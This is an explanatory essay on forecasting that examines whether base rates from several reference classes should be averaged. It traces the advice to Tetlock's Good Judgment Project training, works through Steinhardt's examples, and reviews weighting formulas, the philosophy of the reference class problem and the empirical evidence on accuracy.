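# Combining base rates from several reference classes in forecasting

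## What is the advice, and did Tetlock's training teach it?

To estimate the probability of a future event, forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is the share of past cases in a chosen set where the outcome occurred. That set is called the reference class, or comparison class. Most events belong to many reference classes, which have different base rates. Forecasters are often advised to work out several of these rates and average or weight them, rather than trust one. They tend to associate this advice with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania whose research on forecasting tournaments in the 2010s did much to make base rates a standard first step.

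Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician who teaches forecasting at Berkeley, works through a typical case in *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021). On 3 November 2021, he asked how likely Joe Biden was to be president on 1 November 2024. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or about 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the nine unfinished terms had ended sooner. Excluding those five raises the rate to 49 out of 53, or about 92%. Another estimate uses only Biden's age. He was 78, and actuarial tables gave a yearly risk of death of about 5.1%, which implies about an 85% chance of surviving three years.

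None of these rates is a mistake, but each has a flaw. The 84% includes presidents who died in their first months, a danger Biden had already passed. The 92% corrects for that but still groups him with much younger men. The mortality table accounts for his age but not for assassination, resignation, or his wealth, which is associated with a longer life. One case belongs to many reference classes, which can give different probabilities. This is called the reference class problem. Counting more carefully doesn't solve it, because the forecaster first needs some idea of which events are similar, as David Manheim points out in *Multitudinous outside views*. Knowing the outcome doesn't solve it either, because Biden was still president on the date in question, and a single "yes" fits 84% about as well as it fits 92%.

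Someone following the advice would keep all three rates and report something like their average, 87%. Steinhardt also splits the same question by cause. He estimates about a 2% chance of resignation, removal or the end of the office itself, a 3.5% chance of assassination and a 10.5% chance of natural death. These total 16%, which leaves an 84% chance that Biden stays in office. He can add these rates because they cover separate ways of leaving office, whereas the three rates being averaged are all estimates of the same probability.

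Base rates are part of the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. The inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the particular case. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a 2019 tournament question on whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer. One forecaster reasoned about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch was in 2017, a first step toward a base rate.

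Tetlock's training taught people to look for comparison classes and, in a separate lesson, to average estimates from models, polls and experts. In their summaries of the training, Tetlock and his colleagues do not combine the two lessons into an instruction to average base rates. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* comes closer. It presents merging many perspectives as a general ideal, and one reviewer cites a couple of its endnotes as examples of forecasters combining classes. Later teachers, including Steinhardt, stated the rule explicitly.

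### The tournament and its training

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named roughly the top 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them in teams.

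The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast for each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event. If it happens, the score is 0.02, and if it doesn't, the score is 1.62. On the Biden question, a forecast of 84% would have scored about 0.05 and one of 92% about 0.01. If Biden had left office early, the bolder forecast would have scored worse, about 1.69 against 1.41.

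The GJP randomly assigned its volunteers to training or no training, so it could test whether the training helped, and on average it did. The training never took more than about an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how it changed over the four years. In year 1, one group studied probabilistic reasoning, with the acronym CHAMP as a memory aid, and another learned to build best-case and worst-case scenarios. In year 2, the GJP merged the two courses. In year 3, it revised the guidelines after watching its best forecasters, added a unit on politics, and changed the acronym to CHAMPS KNOW.

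| Letter | CHAMP (from year 1) | CHAMPS KNOW (from year 3) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | (none) | Select the right questions to answer |
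| KNOW | (none) | Power players, norms and protocols, other perspectives, wildcards |

Comparison classes stayed first on the list throughout, but averaging lost its letter in the acronym in year 3. The lessons may still have covered it, since Chang and colleagues include "the value of averaging independent evidence" among the principles common to the training as it evolved.

More importantly, in these accounts the GJP taught people to average estimates and opinions, not base rates. According to Mellers and colleagues, trainees learned to average estimates "from existing models, polls, and expert panels". Chang and colleagues tie the lesson to the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses tends to beat most of the individual guesses. In *How to see into the future* (2014), the economist Tim Harford gives the A in CHAMP as "Average opinions" and tells newspaper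 readers to find out what the experts think and pick a midpoint. In Commoncog's *How the superforecasters do it*, Mellers recalls in an interview that the team taught people how to average professional forecasts.

A trainee who had just read both lessons could easily have gone from one to the other. The GJP may also have had more than one class in mind. Karvetski and colleagues reproduce the C in CHAMPS KNOW with a plural: "Provide relevant classes and calculate base-rates." Mellers and colleagues wonder whether training might help most in the early days of a question, and suggest it could do so "by teaching forecasters to consider multiple reference classes". That is the nearest thing to the advice in their account of the training, but it is a passing guess about timing and doesn't cover what to do when the classes disagree.

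Other descriptions refer to only one reference class. In slides on the training, hosted by the investment bank Nomura, Tetlock defines the outside view as connecting the case to "a reference class" and presents the problem as balancing that view against the inside view. A GJP participant also used a single class in the autumn of 2012, to judge by a worked example in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*. The question was how far the United Nations' food price index would move in September. Over the previous year or so, the index had moved by 3% or more in only four months, three of them falls, so the participant put about two-thirds on a smaller move. The participant then made one adjustment, shifting ten percentage points from falls to rises because of a drought in the United States. The index rose slightly, which was the outcome the participant had considered most likely, and only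 three of the nine forecasters did better. The same post repeats a warning that picking the *proper* reference class "is not straightforward", and its author thought one could spend quite a while looking for a class that fitted the capture of a Somali town.

All of this evidence comes from summaries and recollections of the training. The second-season training text takes up about 25 pages of the supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues. It could include a sentence about averaging across classes that the summaries left out, so we can safely conclude only that such a rule was not one of the headline principles.

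### What *Superforecasting* adds

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner published *Superforecasting* in 2015. Its appendix, which a forum post reproduces as *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, condenses the book and the training into rules. The third is to balance the inside and outside views. Good Judgment, the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, publishes a shortened version of this rule, in which superforecasters "conduct creative searches for comparison classes" even for events that look unique, such as the hunt for the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. The reasoning is that uniqueness comes in degrees. Some people hold that one cannot put a probability on a unique event, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) contrast this with the view that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class.

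A creative search will often turn up several classes, but the commandment doesn't explain how to reconcile them. Its main illustration is Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, who knew that employees underestimate how long their work will take. He would double an employee's estimate and move it to the next unit of time, so that an hour became two days. He would also relax the correction for someone who delivered on schedule. Summers was balancing a single reference class against what he knew about the individual. The book's fifth chapter describes a similar process. The forecaster breaks the question into parts, takes the outside view, then the inside view, and merges them: "So you have an outside view and an inside view."

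In their fifth commandment, Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to merge many views into a single image, which they call the "dragonfly eye" after the insect's compound eye. They add that "There are no paint-by-number rules here", which rules out a formula such as a plain average. In their foreign policy example, a dove who distrusts military threats and a hawk who distrusts appeasement should each take in the other's arguments until they have a sense of when toughness works and when it doesn't. Treating three base rates as three views and merging them in the same spirit would be an extension of the passage. Good Judgment's shortened version keeps the hawks and doves but omits the dragonfly metaphor.

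The usual source on how superforecasters combine reference classes in practice is a 2019 review of the GJP evidence by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Kokotajlo reports that superforecasters who take the outside view often aggregate the forecasts from different reference classes. He introduces the point with the word "anecdotally" and supports it with two examples from the endnotes of *Superforecasting* (pages 304 and 313). These show that some forecasters worked this way, but not how common the habit was, and Tetlock and Gardner did not make it one of the book's commandments. Kokotajlo more or less makes it a rule when he ends his summary of the book's method by telling readers to base the final prediction on an aggregation of "various models, reference classes, other experts, etc." Readers who learned Tetlock's advice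 from this review would have seen reference classes listed among the things to aggregate, which they would not have seen in CHAMP.

The advice does fit an older theme of Tetlock's. Between 1987 and 2003 he collected predictions from political experts, and in *Expert Political Judgment* he divided them by style of thinking into hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and extend it to new subjects with great confidence. Foxes "know many small things", combine information from different sources and doubt their own ability to predict. The foxes forecast better. By analogy, someone who insists that the completion rate of presidential terms settles the Biden question is a hedgehog about base rates, while a fox would also want the mortality table. Manheim says Tetlock's admirers are themselves hedgehogs, with the outside view as their one big thing. The analogy makes the advice attractive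 but doesn't test it, because Tetlock sorted experts by how they thought about politics in general and didn't count the reference classes they used.

### What the courses teach now

Good Judgment sells workshops that run from 45 minutes to eight hours. Its brochure, *Superforecasting Workshops* (2021), lists practice sessions on inside and outside views and on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a question's component parts. Another lesson covers combining participants' forecasts, rather than base rates from several reference classes. In the routine described in a later handout (Good Judgment, 2023), people share information, update their individual forecasts, and then aggregate them. The company reports that this reduced disagreement between individuals by 25% and improved the group's accuracy by 25% over 3,045 forecasts on 200 questions. If one person started from presidential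 terms and another from mortality tables, the group's forecast would reflect both reference classes, but the routine doesn't require any individual to consult more than one.

Steinhardt's Berkeley course does ask that of the individual. In *Combining forecasts* he takes a question about a best-seller list for which he found four reference classes, none with more than 15 data points. CHAMP's averaging drew on other people's judgment, but in the notes that contain the Biden question Steinhardt gives another reason to average, which is to guard against the forecaster's own judgment. He recalls an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its reference class was candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", so the conclusion was already in the definition. No member of the class had ever won, and the writer raised the resulting 0% slightly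 because Trump was polling well. Steinhardt suggests either using the simplest classes available and adjusting only for obvious and objective factors such as age, or averaging over many ways of constructing the class so that no single set of choices dominates.

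## How are several base rates turned into one forecast?

Steinhardt's course works through the whole procedure with a small example. In November 2021, the course staff tried to forecast whether *Will*, the actor Will Smith's memoir, would be one of Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in the week of 21 November. The book had come seventh in its first week on sale and first in its second. Steinhardt copied six weeks of the chart by hand and counted how many similar books were still in the top three a week later. The count was 5 of 15 for all top-three books, 1 of 5 for number ones, 1 of 4 for top-three books that had also been in the top eight the week before, and 1 of 2 for number ones that had been in the top eight the week before.

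None of these classes is very good. The number ones with a previous week in the top eight match *Will* most closely, but there are only two of them. The class of 15 has the most data, but it includes every book that barely qualified at third place.

Steinhardt first scored each class by eye for its size and similarity to *Will*, and used the scores as weights: 6 for the largest class, then 4, 3.5 and 2. The weighted average is (6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/5 + 3.5 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2) ÷ 15.5, or about 0.30. He thought this was too low, because a number-one book should be at least as likely to survive as a typical top-three book, and a third of those survived.

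In his more careful version, he treats each base rate as a noisy estimate of the probability he wants. He guesses that the rate for top-three books is about 0.1 too low for *Will*, so he adds 0.1 to correct this bias. He then guesses how far off each rate would be even with unlimited data, because the class's members differ from *Will*. This error, σ, is 0.07 for the closest class and 0.1 for the others. Small samples add further error, whose variance he estimates as p(1−p)/(N−1), where p is the observed rate and N is the number of cases. He adds this to σ² to get the total variance for each class, then weights the class by one divided by that total.

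| Class | Stayed in the top three | Rate after bias correction | Variance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three last week | 5 of 15 | 0.43 | 0.026 | 51% |
| Number one last week | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 26% |
| Top three last week, top eight the week before | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.073 | 18% |
| Number one last week, top eight the week before | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 5% |

The result is 0.34. The closest class has almost no influence because it contains only two books, too few to estimate a rate well. The bias correction matters more than the weights. Without the extra 0.1, the same weights would give about 0.29, slightly below the rough answer. So the improvement comes from a guess about one class, and the formula mostly just incorporates that guess.

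Every number one is also a top-three book, so the class of number ones partly repeats the evidence from the larger class. Steinhardt then reduced the weight of the number ones by feel and arrived at 0.36. (Halving the weight gives about the same result.) In practice he recommends choosing all the weights by feel, while remembering that they depend on both similarity and sample size.

Another member of the course staff had noticed that autobiographies often stay in the top three for a while and that readers had received this one especially well. That person forecast well above 50% and was right. On the tournament's version of the Brier score, raising the forecast from 30% to 36% improved the score from 0.98 to 0.82, while any forecast above 50% scored better than 0.50. One book isn't enough evidence that the colleague's method was better in general. But averaging the four observed rates with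 any positive weights could not have produced that forecast, because an average can't exceed its highest input.

The sampling formula also fails for a class in which the event never happened. If neither of the two closest books had stayed, p(1−p) would be zero, and a class of two would appear to have no sampling error. Elsewhere in Steinhardt's course, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* teaches a remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (k+1)/(N+2) after k successes in N trials. If someone was late to your first two meetings, the rule gives them a 25% chance of being on time for the next, rather than 0%.

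### Why overlapping classes add little

*Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, by Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, derives the weights. Suppose several estimates are unbiased and have independent errors. The variance of their weighted average is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of that estimate's weight. Minimising this sum, with the weights adding up to one, makes each weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is now the estimate's whole standard error. An estimate with twice the standard error of another gets a quarter of the other's weight.

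Steinhardt and Jagadeesan think weighting by 1/σ² is a bit too aggressive in practice, mainly because most errors aren't independent. They lean towards 1/σ, which gives an estimate with twice the standard error half the weight. They aren't confident about this, and they point out that dependence can also call for giving the noisier estimate even less weight than 1/σ² does. For example, if two independent estimates have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3, the best weights are 90% and 10%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, the best weights are 112.5% and minus 12.5%. The noisy estimate is then useful mainly as a clue to the error the two share. When it is higher than the good one, the good one is probably too high as well. Giving a base rate negative weight is risky, though, if the forecaster has only guessed the correlation.

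The case of equally good estimates is easier to use. If n estimates each have error variance s², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their plain average is

s²(1 + (n−1)r) / n.

If four classes each have a standard error of 0.1 and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, it is about 0.084. Adding more classes of the same kind barely helps, since even an unlimited number would only reduce it to about 0.077. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) expresses the same idea by converting dependent sources into a smaller number of independent ones. Here, the four classes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent classes, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 1.7.

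Professional forecasts behave much like this. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, averaged randomly chosen groups of forecasts from a long-running US survey, using data from 1968 to 2023. Averaging cut the squared error to about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation, and groups of five to ten gave most of the reduction. In the formula above, this ratio approaches the correlation between errors as more forecasts are averaged, so the errors in growth forecasts had a correlation of around 0.8. Those forecasts came from separate people, and the classes that one person builds from six weeks of one chart could easily have more in common. For instance, all four of Steinhardt's classes left out genre, and reweighting them could not remove an error they all shared.

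*On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* shows that ignoring positive correlation can also make the confidence band around a combined forecast much too narrow. In the four-class example, the band would be about 40% too narrow.

A reader of *Multitudinous outside views* suggested in the comments that forecasters should give less weight to classes that are brittle or strongly correlated with others. Manheim replied to a similar proposal that weights are better than nothing but aren't the real answer. His example is forecasting Tesla's share price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 about 90% of the time over the previous year, but it was now $1,800, so the price history was nearly useless however it was weighted. Someone who models share prices as random walks would instead look at the size of past movements, or at the movements implied by option prices. Manheim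 remembers using option prices in the tournament and easily beating superforecasters who had built their own models from historical prices. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the *Will* example in suggesting that a better understanding of what drives the outcome can improve a forecast more than a better average can.

### When averaging is the wrong operation

Averaging makes sense when several base rates are different estimates of the same probability. Sometimes they aren't, and the forecaster should add or multiply instead.

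Rates for separate causes are added together, which is how Steinhardt got his 16% chance that Biden would leave office early. Averaging them would give about 5%, which isn't an estimate of anything. For each cause, he still had to choose between rival rates. Assassins had cut short 4 of 58 terms, or about 7%, but only one killing came more than 288 days into a term, the point Biden had reached, which gives 1.7%. Steinhardt settled on 3.5%. For natural death, he started from the 15% in the actuarial tables and reduced it by 30% because rich men live longer.

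It is easy to confuse adding base rates with averaging them. Another comment on *Multitudinous outside views* describes a disagreement over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, Jeffrey Epstein's associate, would be alive at the start of 2021. One forecaster started from the 0.3% death rate of American women aged 58 and thought 10% was implausibly far from it. The commenter objected that natural death was a small part of the danger. If so, the 0.3% covers one cause of death, and the forecaster should add the other risks to that rate. Averaging it with a death rate for high-profile prisoners would make the forecast too low.

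When pieces of evidence are independent, their effects on the odds multiply. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, the general rate is 10%. If a symptom appears in 27% of the sick and 7% of the healthy, then 270 sick people and 630 healthy people have it, so 30% of the people with the symptom are sick. If a second symptom has the same frequencies, 30% of the people with it are also sick. If the two symptoms occur independently among both the sick and the healthy, about 73 sick people and 44 healthy people have both, so 62% of the people with both are sick. Averaging the two 30% base rates would give 30%.

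The shortcut is to work in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The general rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 30% is odds of 3 to 7, so each symptom multiplies the odds by about 3.9. Multiplying the general odds by this number twice gives about 1.65 to 1, or 62%. This works only if the symptoms are independent evidence. If the second symptom were the first one under another name, the answer would stay at 30%.

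This may be what went wrong with the forecast for *Will*. Being number one and being a popular autobiography are different traits, and if each makes a book more likely to stay on the list, a book with both should do better than either class. Adding autobiographies to the average as a fifth class would not have accounted for that.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Rival estimates of a single rate can be averaged in more than one way. The usual arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%. The alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the odds of the n estimates together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. For the same two estimates, it gives about 1%. If the lower estimate falls to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean drops to 0.3%. The choice hardly matters for less extreme probabilities.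 The three base rates on the Biden question, for example, average to 87% with one method and 88% with the other. Steinhardt chose his 3.5% for assassination subjectively, but it is almost exactly the geometric mean of the odds for his two rates, whereas their arithmetic mean is 4.3%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. In its example, one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a listener has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the ordinary rules of probability give 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, which is too low in that situation. With geometric averaging, a single class with a base rate of 0% also forces the forecast to zero, whatever the other base rates are. This would have happened if Steinhardt had pooled several classes this way for Trump's chances in 2016 and included the class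 of candidates who "could never be president".

But base rates are seldom like those two experts, because usually no class is the right one. In statistics, Bayesian model averaging, often mistaken for a way of combining models, weights each model by how probable the data make it. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that it assumes exactly one model produced all the data, so its weights express only doubt about which one, and as data accumulate, the weight moves to a single model. Minka's example has three overlapping circles, where a point belongs to the target group if it is inside at least two of them. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging does worse as it gets more data, because it shifts all its weight to the circle that fits slightly better alone. This would happen even if the error rates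 were 20% and 19.99%. Minka's solution is to apply the Bayesian method to *combinations* of models. A forecaster who keeps asking which reference class is the true one similarly risks discarding classes that are useful together.

Philosophers who study pooling have mostly considered how to combine different people's opinions. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List 2014) argues that arithmetic averaging can be defended as a procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. It argues that geometric pooling and multiplication can both be defended as ways of getting at the truth, and that the choice between them depends on whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information. This distinction applies roughly to reference classes too. Classes built from the same records resemble people with shared information, so multiplying them would count the same evidence repeatedly.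 Separate traits, such as the two symptoms, are more like private information.

### The narrowest class, or all of them at once

Long before anyone proposed averaging, philosophers suggested using the narrowest class with adequate data, a view usually associated with Hans Reichenbach. Paul Thorn argues for it in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. If a forecaster must give the same probability to all the cases they can't tell apart, no policy is more accurate than using the exact frequency in the narrowest class they can identify. This holds for the Brier score and any other proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

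Thorn's result requires the forecaster to know the frequency exactly, and one book out of two is far too little data for that. Steinhardt's weights are an imperfect compromise for this situation. Even with unlimited data on all four classes, his formula would give the narrowest class only about 40% of the weight, while Thorn's result would give it all the weight. So when a narrow class has plenty of cases, the forecaster should drop the wider classes that contain it.

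Reichenbach's rule also gives no probability when neither of two classes contains the other. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, imagines a man called Robert who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Cars are owned by 60% of residents with south-facing flats and 40% of residents on the third floor. Nobody has counted the people who belong to both groups, and Reichenbach would make no inference until someone had. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would say only that the probability that Robert owns a car is between 40% and 60%.

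Thorn thinks one can do better by pairing every resident of a south-facing flat with every third-floor resident and keeping the pairs in which both own cars or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these pairs, and both people own cars in half of them, so Thorn gives Robert a 50% chance of owning a car. For rates a and b, the chance is ab / (ab + (1−a)(1−b)). Rates of 60% and 70% give 78%, which is higher than either because both rates are above 50%. A referee noticed that one could instead use triples and count one class twice. With rates of 75% and 25%, counting the second class twice gives 25% rather than 50%. Thorn blocks this by limiting the size of the groupings, but admits to having no direct and compelling argument for a limit.

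More seriously, the formula leaves out the general rate. For the patients with two symptoms, it gives about 16%, which is lower than the 30% for either symptom alone, even though each symptom triples the risk. John Pollock's rival formula includes the general rate and gives 62%, the same as multiplying the odds. Thorn objects that Pollock uses the general rate among all objects, which is usually tiny and leads to extreme answers. With a general rate of 1% and two classes at 50%, Pollock's formula gives 99%. This is a good reason to choose the background population carefully, but it gives a forecaster who knows the general rate among comparable cases little reason to ignore it.

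A puzzle in Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) shows how much that rate can matter. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Of the 10 Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. The puzzle is whether Alfred, the only Canadian Scout, paid. The three base rates of 1%, 90% and 67% average 53%. Thorn's formula, applied to Scouts and Canadians, gives 95%, and multiplying the odds, starting from the general rate, gives more than 99%. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case where the evidence supports several competing probabilities. But here it is best to count across the three classes. The 9 paying Scouts and 2 paying Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so one of them must have been both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred.

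Roth and Tolbert's own proposal is for forecasters who make many predictions, such as a hospital predicting which patients will need readmission. It uses multicalibration, a computer science technique that requires a model to be right on average in each of many reference classes. If the model predicts an average readmission risk of 20% for diabetics but 30% of them return, the hospital can correct the model for that class. Each correction lowers the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

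The same idea can settle a disagreement between two models. Patients for whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second form one group, and those for whom it gives a clearly lower risk form another. The larger group becomes a new reference class. The models' average predictions for this class are far apart, so at least one must be wrong, and the outcomes show which. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, bringing two fairly accurate models to within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes about 800 rounds of correction and up to 34,000 data points. They accept that this method doesn't solve the problem for a single prediction. There have been only 58 presidential terms, so a forecaster can check a few broad classes against them, but many different probabilities for Biden would pass those checks.

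## Does consulting several reference classes make forecasts more accurate?

Consulting several reference classes might make forecasts more accurate, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. People who recommend the practice usually cite the Good Judgment Project. Its experiments showed that an hour of training makes forecasters more accurate, and its records suggest that forecasters who use base rates do better than those who don't. Neither finding shows that using several reference classes is better than using one. A few studies come closer to making that comparison, but their results conflict.

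### The effect of training

There is good evidence that the training improved accuracy. Chang and colleagues found that trained volunteers had better average Brier scores than untrained ones in each of the tournament's four years.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability course) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 (scenario course) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
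| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but worthwhile for something that takes less than an hour. If a forecaster put the same probability on the right answer to every yes-or-no question, improving from 0.42 to 0.38 would mean raising that probability from about 54% to 56%.

Random assignment makes it hard, though not impossible, to attribute the gap to anything but the training. Chang and colleagues counted only volunteers who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. In year 1, 152 untrained volunteers qualified, compared with 119 from the probability course, although the groups had started at about the same size. If the less committed trainees dropped out, the course would look better than it was. But dropout can't fully explain the gap, because it was widest in year 2, when slightly more trained than untrained volunteers qualified (205 against 194).

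We can't tell from the experiment which lessons helped. The scenario course had no lesson on base rates, and its students did just as well as those who learned about comparison classes. Trained volunteers also revised their forecasts more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in year 3, compared with 1.9 for untrained volunteers. The tournament averaged scores over every day a question was open, so someone who kept up with the news would score better without reasoning any differently. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the training's benefit in years 1 and 3 to these more frequent revisions. They designed the course to win a tournament and leave isolating the effect of each principle to future research.

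Good Judgment publishes larger figures in a handout that promotes its workshops. Participants in a two-day workshop were 8% less accurate than the crowd on the company's public forecasting site beforehand and 9% more accurate afterwards. There was no control group, the questions changed, and the participants had more practice by the end. Graduates of a longer course, with four sessions and mentoring from superforecasters, were 33% more accurate than untrained people who joined the site at the same time and answered the same questions. But the handout doesn't mention random assignment, and people who sign up for a course with a mentor probably try harder than people who just open an account.

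### Forecasters who use base rates

In year 4, the Good Judgment Project (GJP) asked trained volunteers who explained a forecast to tick which of the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles they had used. The 580 explanations tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.42 for all tagged explanations and 0.49 for explanations by untrained volunteers. The tags for statistical models and selecting the right questions came next, at 0.26 each. Only the comparison classes tag had a statistically significant link with better scores, which Chang and colleagues took as support for the outside view.

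In his AI Impacts review, Kokotajlo was less sure that comparison classes caused the better scores. The tag for post-mortem analysis had a very poor average score of 1.04, which Chang and colleagues attributed to people usually writing post-mortems after bad forecasts. Kokotajlo wondered whether comparison classes had a similar link to good forecasts, because questions with a good reference class may be easier. For example, a question in the 2019 tournament asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more would strike anywhere in the world within about five months. Such earthquakes are rare and well documented, so almost anyone who looks up the record will give a low probability and usually get a nearly perfect score. Another question asked whether Hong Kong's chief executive, Carrie Lam, would suffer a "significant leadership disruption". A reference class for that question is much harder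 to find, and the question is also much harder to forecast by any other method.

Adjusting the scores for question difficulty would address this objection. Chang and colleagues label the scores for the tags as standardised, meaning relative to other people's scores on the same question. But standardised scores should centre on zero, as the study's year 4 averages do (−0.01 and −0.08). The tags' averages of 0.17 and 0.42 look like raw Brier scores. If so, easier questions could account for much of the gap.

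The other tags also count against a causal reading. Explanations tagged "other perspectives" averaged 0.63, significantly worse than the rest. If the tags showed that comparison classes improve forecasts, they would also show that listening to other perspectives harms them, which is the opposite of what Tetlock and Gardner recommend. It is more likely that people use different principles on different kinds of question.

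Karvetski and colleagues thought that box-ticking was a poor guide to how people had reasoned, so they analyzed what forecasters wrote. They trained a program on 200 written rationales, paired so that one used a comparison class and the other didn't. Both rationales in a pair came from the same question, so that the program wouldn't treat a topic word such as "gold" as a sign of base rates. The program relied on words like "year", "average" and "last", and scored each rationale from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain a comparison class. The scores correlated at 0.52 with one author's blind grading of some 330 further rationales.

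They then compared each forecaster's average score with their accuracy. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 online workers in the 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the GJP's data, which covered 69,263 rationales. The scores therefore accounted for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. In year 4 of the GJP, the program's scores predicted accuracy better than the volunteers' own tags did (0.33 against 0.15).

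This largely answers Kokotajlo's objection, because Karvetski and colleagues judged forecasters against other people on the same questions. An easy question gives no advantage when everyone does well on it. But the cause is still unclear, since careful people may both look up base rates and forecast well for other reasons. They also write more, and among the online workers the program's scores correlated with rationale length at over 0.7, although the scores predicted accuracy better than length did. The GJP figure of 0.32 also mixes untrained individuals with trained teams and superforecasters. Training and teamwork improved accuracy and led people to mention comparison classes more, so some of the 0.32 reflects differences between groups, and the 0.18 is probably the better guide.

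Neither measure counts how many reference classes a forecaster used. The program could give the same score to a forecaster who averaged five base rates and one who used a single rate, and the GJP's volunteers had only one box to tick. The study's closest measure is "dialectical complexity", roughly how much a forecaster weighs competing views in a rationale. Its correlations with accuracy were 0.20 and 0.28 in the two datasets, about the same as those for comparison classes. This fits the idea that good forecasters consider more than one view, but the competing views need not involve different reference classes.

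Most of the benefit may come from the first base rate. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003, when US intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, about 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East the figure was about 17%. Any one of these rates should have made the analysts ask what justified their confidence, and averaging them would have added very little.

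### One similar case, or many

Research on analogies bears more directly on whether to use one reference class or several. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, from short lists of options. Experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and noted which option its outcome matched. The researchers used the option matched by the most similar conflict as the forecast, which was right 46% of the time.

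In the working-paper version, Green and Armstrong (2004) reported that experts' forecasts were right 38% of the time when they thought of only one analogy and 56% when they thought of two or more. Each forecast still normally came from just one analogy, which weakens the result as evidence for consulting several. Experts with several analogies may have been able to pick a better match. They may also just have known more about conflicts, since they weren't randomly assigned to think of one analogy or several.

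Accuracy fell when Green and Armstrong combined cases. They tried four ways of using all 210 analogies, including a simple majority and several forms of weighting by similarity. These were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the closest case alone. One expert's answers about the takeover suggest how this could happen. The expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3), and each had ended differently. The closest-case rule uses only the bank takeover, while weighting by similarity gives nearly half the weight to the other two cases, which the expert considered poor matches.

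This is weak evidence against combining. The study covered only eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong report no significance test for this difference. They also counted only whether the chosen option was right, so a method got no credit for producing more sensible probabilities. Each analogy is also a single case, so pooling three of them makes one very small reference class, whereas the advice is about averaging the rates of several classes.

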